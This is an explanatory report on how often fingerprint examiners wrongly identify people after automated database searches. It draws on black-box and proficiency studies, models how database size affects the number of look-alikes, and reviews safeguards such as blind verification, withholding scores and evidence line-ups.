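No police agency appears to have publicly reported letting software alone declare a match to a latent print. Biometric Update's *latent fingerprint software improvements save police time with higher accuracy*, a 2024 interview with an executive of the vendor IDEMIA, describes a fully automatic search after which a certified examiner makes the final decision and judges whether the match is certain enough to serve as evidence. Even Houston's preliminary associations, which the laboratory reported only as leads,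 required an examiner to accept the candidate first.

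## Comparing a look-alike: how often the wrong person is identified

When an examiner accepts a wrong candidate, the laboratory usually has no way of knowing. Researchers therefore run black-box studies, in which they give examiners pairs of prints of known origin and count the errors without asking how the examiners reasoned. In the latest large American study, examiners wrongly identified 0.2 percent of the pairs that came from different sources. In a Chinese test with two such pairs of very similar prints, the error rates were 16 percent for one pair and 28 percent for the other. The risk to an innocent person after a database search depends largely on how often the search produces a pair as misleading as those two.

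### The FBI's test with prints from its own database

The FBI Laboratory and Noblis wanted to know whether NGI was causing examiners to make more mistakes than the smaller database it replaced. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* reports their results, which cover 14,224 answers from 156 working examiners. The exemplars came from NGI searches. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, explain that each examiner was assigned 20 mated and 80 nonmated pairs without knowing the proportion. Examiners could not skip a pair or change the order.

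| Answer | Mated pairs (2,830 answers) | Nonmated pairs (11,394 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% (correct) | 0.2% (false) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (false) | 69.8% (correct) |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Allowing for rounding, 0.2 percent of 11,394 is between 18 and 28 false identifications. One examiner made most of them. That person must have wrongly identified more than a tenth of the nonmated pairs they judged, while the other 155 examiners together made at most 13 such errors, a rate of about 0.1 percent. The average therefore doesn't describe either the one examiner or the rest very well. If one examiner in 156 were typical, a laboratory with 17 examiners, like Houston's, would have about a 10 percent chance of employing someone similar. One person is very weak evidence of how common such examiners are, but this case does show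 that a suspect's risk can depend heavily on who does the comparison.

About 75 examiners judged each nonmated pair, and no two made the same false identification. False exclusions were much more common, and other examiners reproduced 15 percent of them. The two prints in some mated pairs evidently look different to many examiners, perhaps because the finger twisted or slid as it touched the surface.

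The error rates depend partly on which answers are counted. The 0.2 percent is a share of all answers on nonmated pairs, including those where the examiner judged a print to be of no value and never compared it. If only definite conclusions count, the false identification rate is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 69.8), or 0.29 percent, and the false exclusion rate rises from 4.2 to 6.3 percent.

About 9 percent of the planned answers are missing because some examiners did not finish. Examiners could not skip pairs, so they cannot have avoided only the hard ones. But those who found the test difficult may have been more likely to quit, in which case the published rates are somewhat too low.

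### Earlier black-box studies

The 2025 study repeats an earlier one that has shaped most discussion of fingerprint errors. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs each, from a pool of 520 mated and 224 nonmated pairs. They chose difficult nonmated pairs from searches of the FBI's earlier database. Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs, or 0.1 percent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of the mated pairs they compared.

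Five examiners, at least three of them certified, made the six false identifications, and no two made the same one. In one case, 24 of the 30 examiners who saw the pair correctly excluded it and only one identified it. The examiners who made the errors described only two of the six comparisons as difficult, so their sense of difficulty would have been a poor warning. The surface may have been a better warning, since four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanised metal treated with glue fumes and light grey powder, compared with only 18 percent of the latent prints in the nonmated pairs. That combination often made ridges appear light instead of dark.

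Many more examiners made false exclusions. In the test, 85 percent made at least one, although 65 percent of participants had said they were unaware of ever having made one after their training. Their unawareness is understandable, because a laboratory that wrongly excludes the true source seldom sees any sign of the mistake.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* describes a retest in which examiners unknowingly saw some of their old pairs again. The retest included four earlier false identifications, each shown to the examiner who had made it, and no one repeated the mistake. Examiners repeated 30 percent of their false exclusions. These results fit the idea that most false identifications in these studies were lapses, while some false exclusions came from misleading prints.

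As a share of all answers, including prints of no value, false identifications rose from 0.11 to 0.2 percent between the two studies and false exclusions fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent. The headline rates, which show false identifications doubling and false exclusions nearly halving, are not directly comparable because their denominators differ. The rise in false identifications is small enough to be chance, especially since one person made most of those errors in the later study. The 2025 study found no evidence that NGI's closer look-alikes had increased the rate of false identifications, and suggests that precautions at some agencies may be working.

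That reading is fair, but the latent prints in the later study were probably clearer. In 2011 the average examiner identified only 32 percent of the mated pairs, compared with 62.6 percent overall in the later study. Clearer prints make it easier to reject a look-alike, so they could have hidden an increase in risk from the larger database.

In 2014, the Miami-Dade police reported a higher rate of false identifications, 3.0 percent, along with 7.5 percent false exclusions. They had tested 109 examiners on 80 latent prints, 24 of which had no true source among the exemplars. *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (2018) discusses several recalculations of the 3.0 percent figure, including 1.1 percent from a committee on fingerprint standards. One difficulty was that examiners gave inconclusive answers in nearly 30 percent of decisions when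 the true source was absent and about 14 percent when it was present, so the review rejects using a single inconclusive rate for both. Leaving out inconclusive answers would raise the 3.0 percent to a little over 4 percent.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) write in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* that a presidential advisory council relied on just two black-box studies, the 2011 study and the Miami-Dade study, when it accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method in 2016. They do not dispute that examiners can be very accurate. But they argue that because examiners have no standardised method, the studies measure a mixture of personal approaches, so a low error rate in one group does not guarantee a low rate in another.

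### Two misleading pairs in China

A close non-match is a pair of prints that look very alike but come from different fingers. In *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, Koehler and Liu (2020) put two such pairs into a compulsory online proficiency test for 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. In these pairs, examiners saw eight minutiae that agreed, followed by one that did not. Senior examiners did the work, and each agency had five days to submit its results.

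For the first pair, 17 of 107 answers (15.9 percent) were false identifications. For the second, 27 of 96 (28.1 percent) were. If all 125 agencies had answered and none of the additional answers had been wrong, the rates would still have been about 14 and 22 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few answers. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first pair runs from 9.5 to 24.2 percent, but even its lower end is more than 40 times the American average.

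The examiners' comments suggest that the errors happened in two ways. Many of those who made a false identification recorded no important difference between the prints. A smaller group noticed differences but dismissed them as artefacts, meaning accidental marks from the surface or the way the finger touched it. Dismissing a difference is sometimes correct, since two impressions of the same finger never agree perfectly. But with a close non-match, an examiner who wrongly dismisses the differences discards the only evidence that points to another person.

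### Why the rates are so far apart

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of pairs. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, report that researchers had already used the first Chinese pair in two other tests. It misled 11 of 124 examiners (about 9 percent) in one and 3 of 29 (about 10 percent) in the other. The Chinese rate was higher, but the difference could be chance. A pair that misleads about a tenth of examiners in three groups is much harder than the average pair in a black-box study.

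The FBI-Noblis results point to the same conclusion. About 75 examiners judged each of the 151 nonmated pairs. If a pair had misled them as often as the first Chinese pair misled examiners, about 12 would have made a false identification, but no pair misled more than one. So none of these pairs was nearly as misleading as the Chinese pair, at least under the conditions of that test.

An average error rate over many pairs can obscure a few very hard ones, and a test of two hard pairs cannot give an average. Researchers have found results between these extremes. Eldridge and colleagues describe a 2012 study with five cases involving close non-matches found by searching about 600 million fingerprint images. Among 158 experts, the false positive rate was 2.2 percent. Bullet comparison has the same problem. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a 2023 proficiency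 test in which examiners wrongly matched 19.2 percent of the bullets that came from a different gun of a similar type.

The option of answering "inconclusive" also made the American test safer. Examiners gave that answer for 12.9 percent of the nonmated pairs, whereas the Chinese instructions discouraged it, in line with casework practice there. If similar pressure had turned one in fifty of the American inconclusive answers into false identifications (an invented fraction), the error rate would have risen by about 0.26 percentage points, to more than double.

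Statisticians disagree about how to count inconclusive answers. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) points out that researchers almost always treat them as correct, which lets an examiner avoid errors by never reaching a conclusion. Counting them as errors would be no better, because an inconclusive answer about a poor print may be appropriate and does not accuse anyone. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, ask separately whether the examiner followed the method and how well the method distinguishes mated from nonmated pairs. A single error rate mixes these questions together, even though an examiner can follow the method perfectly and give an inconclusive answer that does nothing to distinguish the pairs. Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’*, treats the share of such answers as a description of how assertive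 an examiner is. The most useful report gives all the answers separately, as the FBI-Noblis table does, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

Removing the inconclusive option does not by itself produce false identification rates as high as the Chinese ones. Eldridge and colleagues removed it in an experiment with 18 nonmated pairs that they had judged to be good look-alikes, and they cropped the latent prints to hide obvious differences. The examiners still made very few false identifications. They knew the study was about close non-matches, which the researchers think may have put them on guard. The pairs may also have been less similar than the Chinese ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but warning examiners takes little effort, and it would be worth testing whether a warning helps them in ordinary casework.

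Critics also object that the American examiners were mostly volunteers. Most of the 2011 participants came forward themselves, although employers encouraged or required some to take part. The later study openly invited examiners from government agencies. Volunteers may be more confident or more careful than their colleagues, and people who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2023) concludes that unsuitable sampling and missing answers make the published rates unreliable as estimates for the whole profession. The Chinese test was compulsory, which avoids the problem of volunteers, but the examiners still knew they were being tested.

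The criticism is sound, though nobody knows how large the effect is. The examiner who made most of the errors in the 2025 study took part despite having to volunteer. Test conditions could also change how much agreement between two prints examiners require before they identify someone. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that researchers have limited information about how examiners set this threshold in casework. If examiners are more cautious in tests, the published false identification rates are too low.

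The lack of verification has the opposite effect. Most laboratories have a second examiner check identifications, but neither FBI-Noblis study did, so fewer of the errors would have reached a final report in casework. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes the 2011 rates as an upper limit, partly for this reason and partly because the researchers deliberately included difficult pairs. That limit applies to the average comparison, and the rate can be much higher for a very close look-alike, as it was for the Chinese pairs.

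### What a larger database adds

Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) argue in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* that the more comparisons are made to reach a single conclusion, the more false matches one should expect. They developed the argument for cut wires, where an examiner may have to try many alignments, and treat database searches as another case of the same problem.

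If a randomly chosen finger has probability p of closely resembling a particular latent print, a database of N fingers will contain on average

expected number of look-alikes = N × p

Suppose that p is one in 100 million. This value is invented, and the real one will differ from print to print. Dror and Wertheim's experimental database held about 3,000 people, or 30,000 fingers, so it would contain an average of 0.0003 look-alikes per latent print, or one for about every 3,300 latent prints. A database of a billion fingers would contain an average of 10 per latent print and would be very likely to contain at least one.

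If the true source is not in the database, one of those 10 look-alikes may well be ranked first. A national search might produce in an afternoon a resemblance so close that an examiner comparing random pairs could go an entire career without seeing one like it.

The FBI's database has more than doubled since the first FBI-Noblis study, from about 580 million fingers in 2009 to 1.28 billion in 2021, according to the draft instructions for the later study, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*. With the same p, the expected number of look-alikes rises from 5.8 to 12.8. NGI also stores several impressions of each finger, where the earlier system kept one. Each impression has its own distortions, so an innocent person's finger has more chances to resemble the latent print.

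Doubling the size of a database makes its closest look-alike only slightly more convincing. Suppose that each additional matching minutia makes a chance resemblance ten times rarer (again an invented figure). A database would then have to be ten times larger before its closest look-alike typically shared one more minutia with the latent print. Growth from 580 million to 1.28 billion fingers would add only about a third of a minutia, while growth from 30,000 to 1.28 billion would add between four and five.

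This could help explain why the 2025 study found no clear increase in false identifications. It also suggests that better search software may have mattered more than the number of records. According to the draft instructions, NGI's improved software was expected to return wrong candidates that were much more similar to the searched print than those the old system returned. A close look-alike in the database can mislead an examiner only if the software returns it, and newer software is more likely to do so.

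The quality of the latent print can matter more than either. On the same assumption, losing three usable minutiae to a smudge makes p a thousand times larger, so the billion-finger database would contain about 10,000 look-alikes instead of 10. They would agree with the latent print on fewer minutiae, and a careful examiner might call many of them inconclusive, but having so many makes a large search with a poor print risky.

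Some parts of the hand may also have more look-alikes. Ten experts who worked with Eldridge and colleagues listed areas they suspected of this, including deltas, where ridges flowing from three directions meet, and places where many ridges end in the same direction. They also included areas near a small ambiguous feature, which an examiner could easily misread and then give too much weight. When the researchers tested the list, examiners made more false identifications with prints from other areas than with prints from the listed ones. Both groups had very few errors, so the test neither confirms nor disproves the list.

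### A thousand searches

The 2011 error rate of 0.1 percent means about one mistake in every 1,000 comparisons of nonmated pairs. The National Institute of Justice wrongly explains it as one mistake in every 1,000 identifications. The rate alone does not show how many identifications are wrong, because that also depends on how often examiners compare a latent print with its true source and how often they compare it with someone else's print.

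The following example calculates the share of wrong identifications in 1,000 searches. It combines test results with invented figures, so it shows how the risk can vary but does not estimate the risk for any real laboratory.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the examiner compares | Only rank 1 | Simplification |
| Searches with the true source at rank 1 | 300, then 100 | Invented |
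| Chance of identifying the true source | 62.6% | 2025 FBI-Noblis study |
| Chance of wrongly identifying an ordinary wrong candidate | 0.2% | 2025 FBI-Noblis study |
| Wrong candidates as hard as the first Chinese pair | None, then 5% | Invented |
| Chance of wrongly identifying one of those | 15.9% | Koehler and Liu |
| Verification by a second examiner | None | Simplification |

If the true source ranks first in 300 of 1,000 searches, the examiner makes 300 × 0.626 = 188 correct identifications. In the other 700 searches, the examiner makes 700 × 0.002 = 1.4 false identifications, or 0.7 percent of all identifications.

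If 5 percent of the 700 wrong candidates (35) are as hard as the first Chinese pair, they lead to 35 × 0.159 = 5.6 false identifications. The other 665 lead to 1.3, for a total of about 7, or 3.5 percent of all identifications. The last two rows of the table below show the same calculation with 100 true sources.

| True source at rank 1 | Very hard wrong candidates | Correct identifications | False identifications | Share of identifications that are false |
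|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 searches | None | 188 | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| 300 searches | 5% | 188 | 6.9 | 3.5% |
| 100 searches | None | 63 | 1.8 | 2.8% |
| 100 searches | 5% | 63 | 8.9 | 12.4% |

The examiner is equally skilled in all four rows. When fewer rank 1 candidates are the true source, false identifications rise only slightly, but there are far fewer correct ones. Ulery and colleagues likewise note that mated pairs in casework are far more common when detectives supply the suspects than when a database search does. An identification after a search is therefore more likely to be wrong, even before allowing for closer look-alikes.

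Casework in Houston gives a rough check on the 300. According to CSAFE, about a fifth of the laboratory's searches led to a potential identification. Examiners there searched only prints they considered good enough, so the relevant identification rate from the FBI-Noblis study is the one that excludes prints of no value, about 74 percent instead of 62.6. At that rate, the true source would have to be among the candidates in a little under 30 percent of searches to produce Houston's share of potential identifications. The first two rows are closer to Houston's casework, although a laboratory with a smaller database or poorer prints could resemble the last two.

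The 5 percent figure is harder to defend, because none of the 151 nonmated pairs in the 2025 study was as misleading as the first Chinese pair. At 5 percent, there would have been seven or eight such pairs, each misleading about a dozen examiners. If the 151 pairs are treated as a random sample of NGI's wrong candidates, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 2 percent of those candidates are that misleading. With 2 percent and 300 true sources, the example gives 3.6 false identifications, or 1.9 percent of the total.

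However, the pairs were not a random sample of casework. The latent prints came from only 23 people, and the examiners were free to answer "inconclusive". Eldridge and colleagues checked 467 randomly chosen cases in their library of search results and agreed that 35, or 7.5 percent, were good look-alikes. This is weak support for a figure above 5 percent, because the researchers had built the library partly to find look-alikes, and the ones they tested misled very few examiners. The share of candidates that would mislead an unwarned examiner in casework is unknown, but once it exceeds about 1.2 percent, these very hard candidates cause more false identifications in this example than all the others combined.

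An examiner who compares more than one candidate to avoid missing the true source also takes on some additional risk of a false identification. If the examiner compared ten candidates in each search, and the 0.2 percent rate applied to every wrong one, 9,700 nonmated comparisons would produce about 19 false identifications instead of 1.4. The actual increase is probably smaller, because candidates further down the list tend to look less like the latent print.

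Differences between examiners could matter more than all of this. The worst performer in the 2025 study wrongly identified at least roughly 12 percent of nonmated pairs. If an examiner with a 12 percent rate handled all 1,000 searches, they would make 84 false identifications and 188 correct ones. Nearly a third of the people they identified would not have left the print.

A second examiner would probably catch most of those mistakes, since nobody else in the study repeated them. When the Miami-Dade police added verification to their test, the false identification rate fell from 3.0 percent to zero, though the set of verified decisions was much smaller. Very close look-alikes are more dangerous because they can mislead both examiners. A second examiner who worked independently and was as easily misled as the Chinese participants would repeat a mistake on the first Chinese pair about one time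 in six, and on the second more than one time in four.

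## Checking the identification: procedures that limit deference

A laboratory can check an identification at several points, starting before the examiner sees any candidates. Standards bodies recommend most of these checks, but the evidence for them is uneven. Even blind verification, in which a second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion, is supported more by argument than by experiment.

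### Marking the latent print before the search

The first safeguard, aimed at false identifications, is to complete the analysis step and record the latent print's features before any candidate appears.

Huang, in *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques*, calls linear sequential unmasking the best-known protocol for managing what examiners know. The examiner works from the evidence towards the suspect, receives information in a set order, and documents each judgement before moving on. After a database search, the examiner would mark the latent print before seeing the exemplars, and would learn the ranks and scores only after reaching a conclusion.

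An experiment with working examiners supports the first step. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim compared examiners' judgements of latent prints shown alone and beside an exemplar. Examiners were more likely to call a latent print suitable for comparison when it was shown beside a non-matching exemplar, even when the latent print was highly unsuitable. The experiment tested judgements of suitability, so it doesn't show how many false identifications the safeguard would prevent.

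The safeguard takes little extra work in a database search, because an examiner who marks minutiae for the search has already created the record. But if the software extracts the features itself, there is no such record. If the examiner dislikes the first list, marks the print again and resubmits it, the second set of marks was made after seeing candidates, so the laboratory needs to keep both sets.

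*Best Practice Recommendation for Comparison and Evaluation of Friction Ridge Impressions* (2022), a ballot draft from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board, calls for an identification to rest on at least eight minutiae that the examiner was certain of and had documented before the comparison. If it doesn't, the laboratory should add checks, such as blind verification. A comparison also no longer counts as simple if the examiner altered three or more features after seeing the exemplar. The board acknowledges that it chose the number eight by consensus and did not derive it scientifically.

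The draft lets examiners change their marks, which is sensible because a clear exemplar can draw their attention to a real feature they overlooked. An examiner could still defeat the rule by marking every doubtful spot at the start and later keeping only those that fit the candidate.

### Hiding or shuffling ranks and scores

The next safeguard limits examiners' access to the system's ranks and scores, to keep them from treating the top candidate as the likely answer. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* is an August 2026 draft from the committees that write forensic standards under NIST. (ABIS is the newer name for AFIS.) It lets each laboratory decide whether to show examiners the ranks and scores, and says the laboratory should weigh the accuracy gained against the potential for bias. It suggests revealing the information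 later or keeping it from the second examiner.

The best argument for hiding ranks is that false identifications in Dror and Wertheim's experiments clustered near the top of the list, though similarity may explain part of that. Seeing a likelihood ratio can also make an examiner less certain. *Issues of Bias and Statistics*, a set of slides by Langenburg, describes a 2010 experiment in which some examiners saw a likelihood ratio for each pair. One of them was inclined to exclude a close non-match but wrote that "your LR likes it, so it has caused me to be uncertain". But the tools tested in that experiment had little effect on errors overall.

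Hiding the ranks also throws away useful information. In NIST's results for the capture-challenge prints, the leading program ranked the true source first in about 95 percent of the searches where the 100 candidates included that person. The gap between the first two scores can be even more informative. Tom and colleagues report that when the gap was 1,200 or more in the FBI Laboratory's tests, the first candidate was the true source in 99.3 percent of trials. That figure would be lower in casework if a larger share of searches had no true source in the database.

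Shuffling a list of 20 candidates puts the true source at position 10.5 on average, so an examiner who stops at the first match would make about ten comparisons instead of one. If the laboratory requires all 20 comparisons, shuffling adds no work, but the examiner may be tired or bored by the time the right person appears. In one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, examiners missed more true matches when the list was reordered, although the next experiment did not repeat the result. Those examiners probably still believed that the order meant something, so a laboratory that shuffles its lists should tell its examiners that it does.

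A better compromise is to keep the candidates in ranked order, so that examiners can decide where to start, but withhold the scores until they have recorded a conclusion. The scores can then serve as a check. OSAC recommends that reviewers concentrate on decisions that don't fit the score, such as a "hit" with a low score or a "no hit" with a high one. This review could catch both false identifications and missed matches, provided the reviewer remembers that the score can also be wrong.

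### Comparing every candidate

An examiner who looks only at the first few candidates will miss a true source further down. The 2026 draft recommends that laboratories record which candidates each examiner viewed and what the examiner decided about each.

The workload depends on the length of the candidate list. At the rate Houston's examiners searched in 2018, lists of ten candidates would have meant about 7,000 comparisons per examiner that year, or 30 per working day. This is feasible because most candidates are easy to reject, but it is monotonous. OSAC tells laboratories to allow for "task disinterest" when searches seldom succeed. The likely failure is that an examiner will open every candidate but click "no hit" after a glance.

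Nobody is likely to notice a missed match. The 2026 draft acknowledges that an examiner working in the search software may record "no hit" where an ordinary examination would require a formal exclusion. The AAFS Standards Board's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Verification Component in Friction Ridge Examination* (2023), a draft addendum, requires a second examiner for every identification, but a footnote exempts the individual candidates returned by a database search. The exemption is reasonable, since verifying every candidate would double the work, but it leaves missed matches unchecked. Repeating the search after a software upgrade, as the 2026 draft recommends, gives the laboratory another chance to find them.

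Longer lists include few additional true sources, so a laboratory would probably do better to have its examiners carefully compare every candidate on a short list than to give them a long list that they skim.

### Asking for more from a database candidate

A candidate from a large database calls for more agreement than a suspect whom detectives found. The difficulty is deciding how much more.

Suppose again that each additional matching minutia makes a chance resemblance ten times rarer. Going from one suspect's ten fingers to a database of 1.28 billion multiplies the expected number of look-alikes by 128 million. To offset that increase, the examiner would need about eight more matching minutiae, which together make a chance resemblance 100 million times rarer. Many latent prints don't have eight more minutiae to compare, so a rule this strict would prevent a great many correct identifications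 as well as false ones.

The American drafts apply the same eight-minutia rule whether detectives or a database supplied the candidate. OSAC also asks laboratories to consider database size before searching a poor print, and to apply extra checks to some of the resulting identifications. These include cases with only one identification from a search, complex comparisons, high-profile cases, and prints whose agreement lies mostly near a delta. SWGFAST's *Standard for the Application of Blind Verification of Friction Ridge Examinations* (2012), from an earlier working group of examiners, had already singled out identifications from low-quality AFIS searches.

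The rule about deltas rests more on professional experience than on data, since Eldridge and colleagues' experiment did not confirm the suspicion behind it. The rule about single identifications has a better rationale. If a search leads to a person and a second print from the scene also matches that person, a coincidence becomes much less likely, but a laboratory with only one print has no such confirmation.

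Extra checks work best when they are triggered by a fact in the case file, such as the use of a database search, because examiners' sense of difficulty is a poor guide to the risk of error.

Training on close non-matches could teach examiners not to explain away real differences, as some of the Chinese examiners did. A laboratory can create practice material by searching a database with latent prints of known origin, removing the true source from the results and keeping the best remaining candidates. Examiners then learn what a coincidental resemblance from a database looks like. Eldridge and colleagues' forewarned participants had a low error rate, but this doesn't show that such caution would last in casework. Training could also make examiners so wary that they call good matches inconclusive.

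### A second examiner who does not know the answer

In open verification, the second examiner can see the first examiner's conclusion and notes, which are withheld in blind verification. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019), also a draft, specifies that a blind verifier should receive only unmarked, unenhanced images of the latent print and the exemplar. The verifier then repeats the analysis, comparison and evaluation, and records a conclusion before learning the first examiner's. The draft recommends blind verification as a minimum for single identifications from a database search, high-profile cases and complex prints.

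The main worry about open verification is that the second examiner will simply agree with the first. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested this with 43 fingerprint specialists, who each judged the same six pairs. Sixteen saw conclusions attributed to an internationally recognised expert, along with what looked like the agency's report. Twelve saw conclusions attributed to an ordinary trained examiner. The other 15 saw only the prints.

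According to Langenburg and colleagues, the specialists who saw a supposed first opinion became more cautious, giving significantly fewer definite conclusions than the control group and making fewer errors. The researchers ran a similar test with 86 medical students, who were much more easily influenced, especially when the supposed first opinion was wrong. The students made 46 errors, compared with 4 by the specialists who saw the biasing information. That difference is far too large to explain by the larger number of students.

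The result is reassuring about false identifications, but a test with six pairs could easily miss an effect that appears only with the hardest look-alikes. It also could not reproduce the working relationship between colleagues who verify each other's cases every week. A verifier who reports "inconclusive" out of caution may block a correct identification.

Langenburg's slides summarise an experiment by Dror and Charlton in which six experts unknowingly re-examined eight of their own past cases each. Six of the 48 conclusions changed, four of them when the researchers had supplied biasing information. The slides also cite a review by the criminologist Simon Cole of 22 known cases of mistaken fingerprint evidence. Nine of those cases had involved three or more examiners, so verification can evidently fail several times in a row. The review cannot be used to estimate how often this happens,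 because an error that a verifier catches never becomes a known case.

Nobody has settled whether blind verification catches more errors than open verification. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) lists this as a research need and notes that no complete, well-designed study of the costs and benefits has appeared. One team had compared the two methods in 2021 but had not published the results. OSAC acknowledges that its documents recommend blind verification without data to support it.

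The FBI-Noblis black-box studies give some indirect support for blind verification. Examiners seldom repeated each other's errors, so a second examiner working blind would probably catch most false identifications, and most false exclusions too if the laboratory verified exclusions. But the examiners did not know each other's answers, so the studies don't show how well open verification would have worked.

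### Why two examiners are not two independent checks

Even when two examiners never speak, their errors can coincide, because the software has given both of them the same misleading pair. Let p be the chance that an examiner wrongly identifies a particular wrong candidate. If two equally skilled examiners work separately, then

share of wrong candidates that get past both = average of p²

This average is larger than the square of the average error rate whenever some candidates are harder than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, 95 percent of wrong candidates had a p of 0.2 percent and 5 percent had a p of 15.9 percent. The average is just under 1 percent. Squaring it suggests that about 1 wrong candidate in 10,000 would get past both examiners. The correct calculation is

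0.95 × 0.002² + 0.05 × 0.159² ≈ 0.0013

or about 1 in 790, which is 13 times as many. Verification would still be worth having. It would reduce the false identifications in that example from about seven to about one. But almost all of those that remained would come from the very close look-alikes.

A shared expectation can make the overlap worse. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the verifier can guess the first examiner's conclusion just from receiving the pair, even if the images are clean. Mixing in exclusions and inconclusive comparisons would prevent this. In a small laboratory, the verifier may also know whose case it is and how serious the crime was.

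The usual objection to blind testing is the workload. Langenburg's slides quote a 2004 textbook, co-written by Champod, that calls systematic blind testing unnecessary for most routine examinations and recommends reserving it for potentially problematic prints. But the workload need not be enormous. Houston's examiners accepted a candidate in about 2,600 searches in 2018, roughly 150 per examiner, or three a week. Someone would also have to prepare the clean images and keep the first result hidden. Starting with single identifications from database searches would reduce the number of checks and focus them where a look-alike is most likely.

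### Evidence line-ups

An evidence line-up places the suspect's print among "fillers", similar prints from people known to be innocent. The examiner decides which print, if any, matches without knowing which one belongs to the suspect, so information that incriminates the suspect is of little use. A match to a filler also exposes a mistake immediately, whereas a wrong match to a lone suspect can go unnoticed for years.

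A candidate list looks similar, but nobody on it is known to be innocent, so a wrong identification looks the same as a correct one.

*The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* reports a test with 43 experienced examiners, who compared prints either one to one or in line-ups. They made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers with line-ups. Errors were rare under both procedures, but the line-ups occasionally revealed one that would otherwise have gone undetected.

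Students did far worse, which makes the side effects easier to see. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025), 347 undergraduates watched a two-and-a-half-minute training video and then judged eight sets of prints. The line-ups contained the suspect's print and three fillers.

| Answer | One print, suspect is the source | One print, suspect is innocent | Line-up, suspect is the source | Line-up, suspect is innocent |
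|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect matches | 67.7% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| A filler matches | – | – | 40.8% | 60.1% |
| No match | 32.3% | 64.3% | 20.7% | 26.7% |

The line-up protected innocent suspects mostly by diverting wrong matches to the fillers. When the suspect was innocent, the students still matched somebody in 73 percent of the line-ups, about twice the rate with a single print. A match to the suspect became stronger evidence, but "no match" became much weaker evidence, because students gave that answer almost as often when the suspect was the source as when the suspect was innocent. Telling students whenever they picked a filler did not correct their overconfidence. A second experiment with forensic science students also found more overconfidence with line-ups.

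Good fillers are hard to find. Huang wrote software to choose them from a public NIST collection of about 1,900 prints and asked an expert examiner to assess the results. The examiner had to study the prints carefully, but Huang concluded that only a very large database could supply fillers similar enough to challenge an expert.

Police laboratories can draw fillers from their databases, but a further problem arises when the candidate also came from a database search. The software selected the closest match it could find, so fillers from the same database will usually look less like the latent print. The search can find an innocent person whose print closely resembles the latent print, and that resemblance would also make the person's print stand out in the line-up. Line-ups may therefore give less protection to people found through a search than to people whom detectives suspect for other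 reasons. They are probably most practical at verification, where a few fillers would stop the verifier from assuming that the only print supplied must be the match.

### When the examiners disagree

Blind verification will produce more open disagreements, and it can lose its value if the laboratory settles them informally. A senior examiner may persuade a junior one, or a supervisor may keep asking new verifiers until one agrees, and the final report would then look unanimous.

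AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Best Practice Recommendation 142* stresses the need for a written policy and lists discussion, blind verification, a consensus review and an outside agency as possible ways to resolve a conflict. The 2019 draft on verification requires a consensus of several examiners when two reach opposite conclusions. It suggests that a third person may examine the prints blind if the first examiner answers "inconclusive" and the verifier identifies someone.

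Taking the majority conclusion of several examiners protects against both false identifications and false exclusions, but it takes up several people's time. A majority can still be wrong about a close look-alike, for the same reason that two examiners can. The laboratory should keep each examiner's first conclusion, made before any discussion, because a later reviewer will learn more from a two-to-one split than from the agreed result.

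### What the standards require

American guidance now covers nearly all these steps, but mostly as recommendations. The drafts use "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice, and they usually use "should" for blind verification. When a commenter on the AAFS Standards Board's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Resolution of Conflicts in Friction Ridge Examination* asked the board to make blind verification the default, the board refused. Its 2022 draft on comparison defines an "independent" examination as one that an examiner carries out autonomously, possibly knowing the earlier conclusion. A reader who sees "independently verified" in a report could easily assume that the verifier did not know it.

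Of the two relevant recommendations, only the one on conflicts is in OSAC's registry of endorsed standards. It has been there since February 2024, according to OSAC's *Friction Ridge Subcommittee* page. The one on verification, the AAFS Standards Board's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Verification Component in Friction Ridge Examination* (2022), is published and has an addendum from June 2024.

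For laboratories that release search results before a qualified examiner has reviewed them, the 2026 draft also recommends a warning that the results are not enough for an arrest, a warrant or charges, and it forbids calling them identifications. In Britain, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Validation* (2020) gives guidance on validating the search algorithm. OSAC's draft also recommends testing the system every year and after each upgrade, using both prints that have a match in the database and prints that don't.

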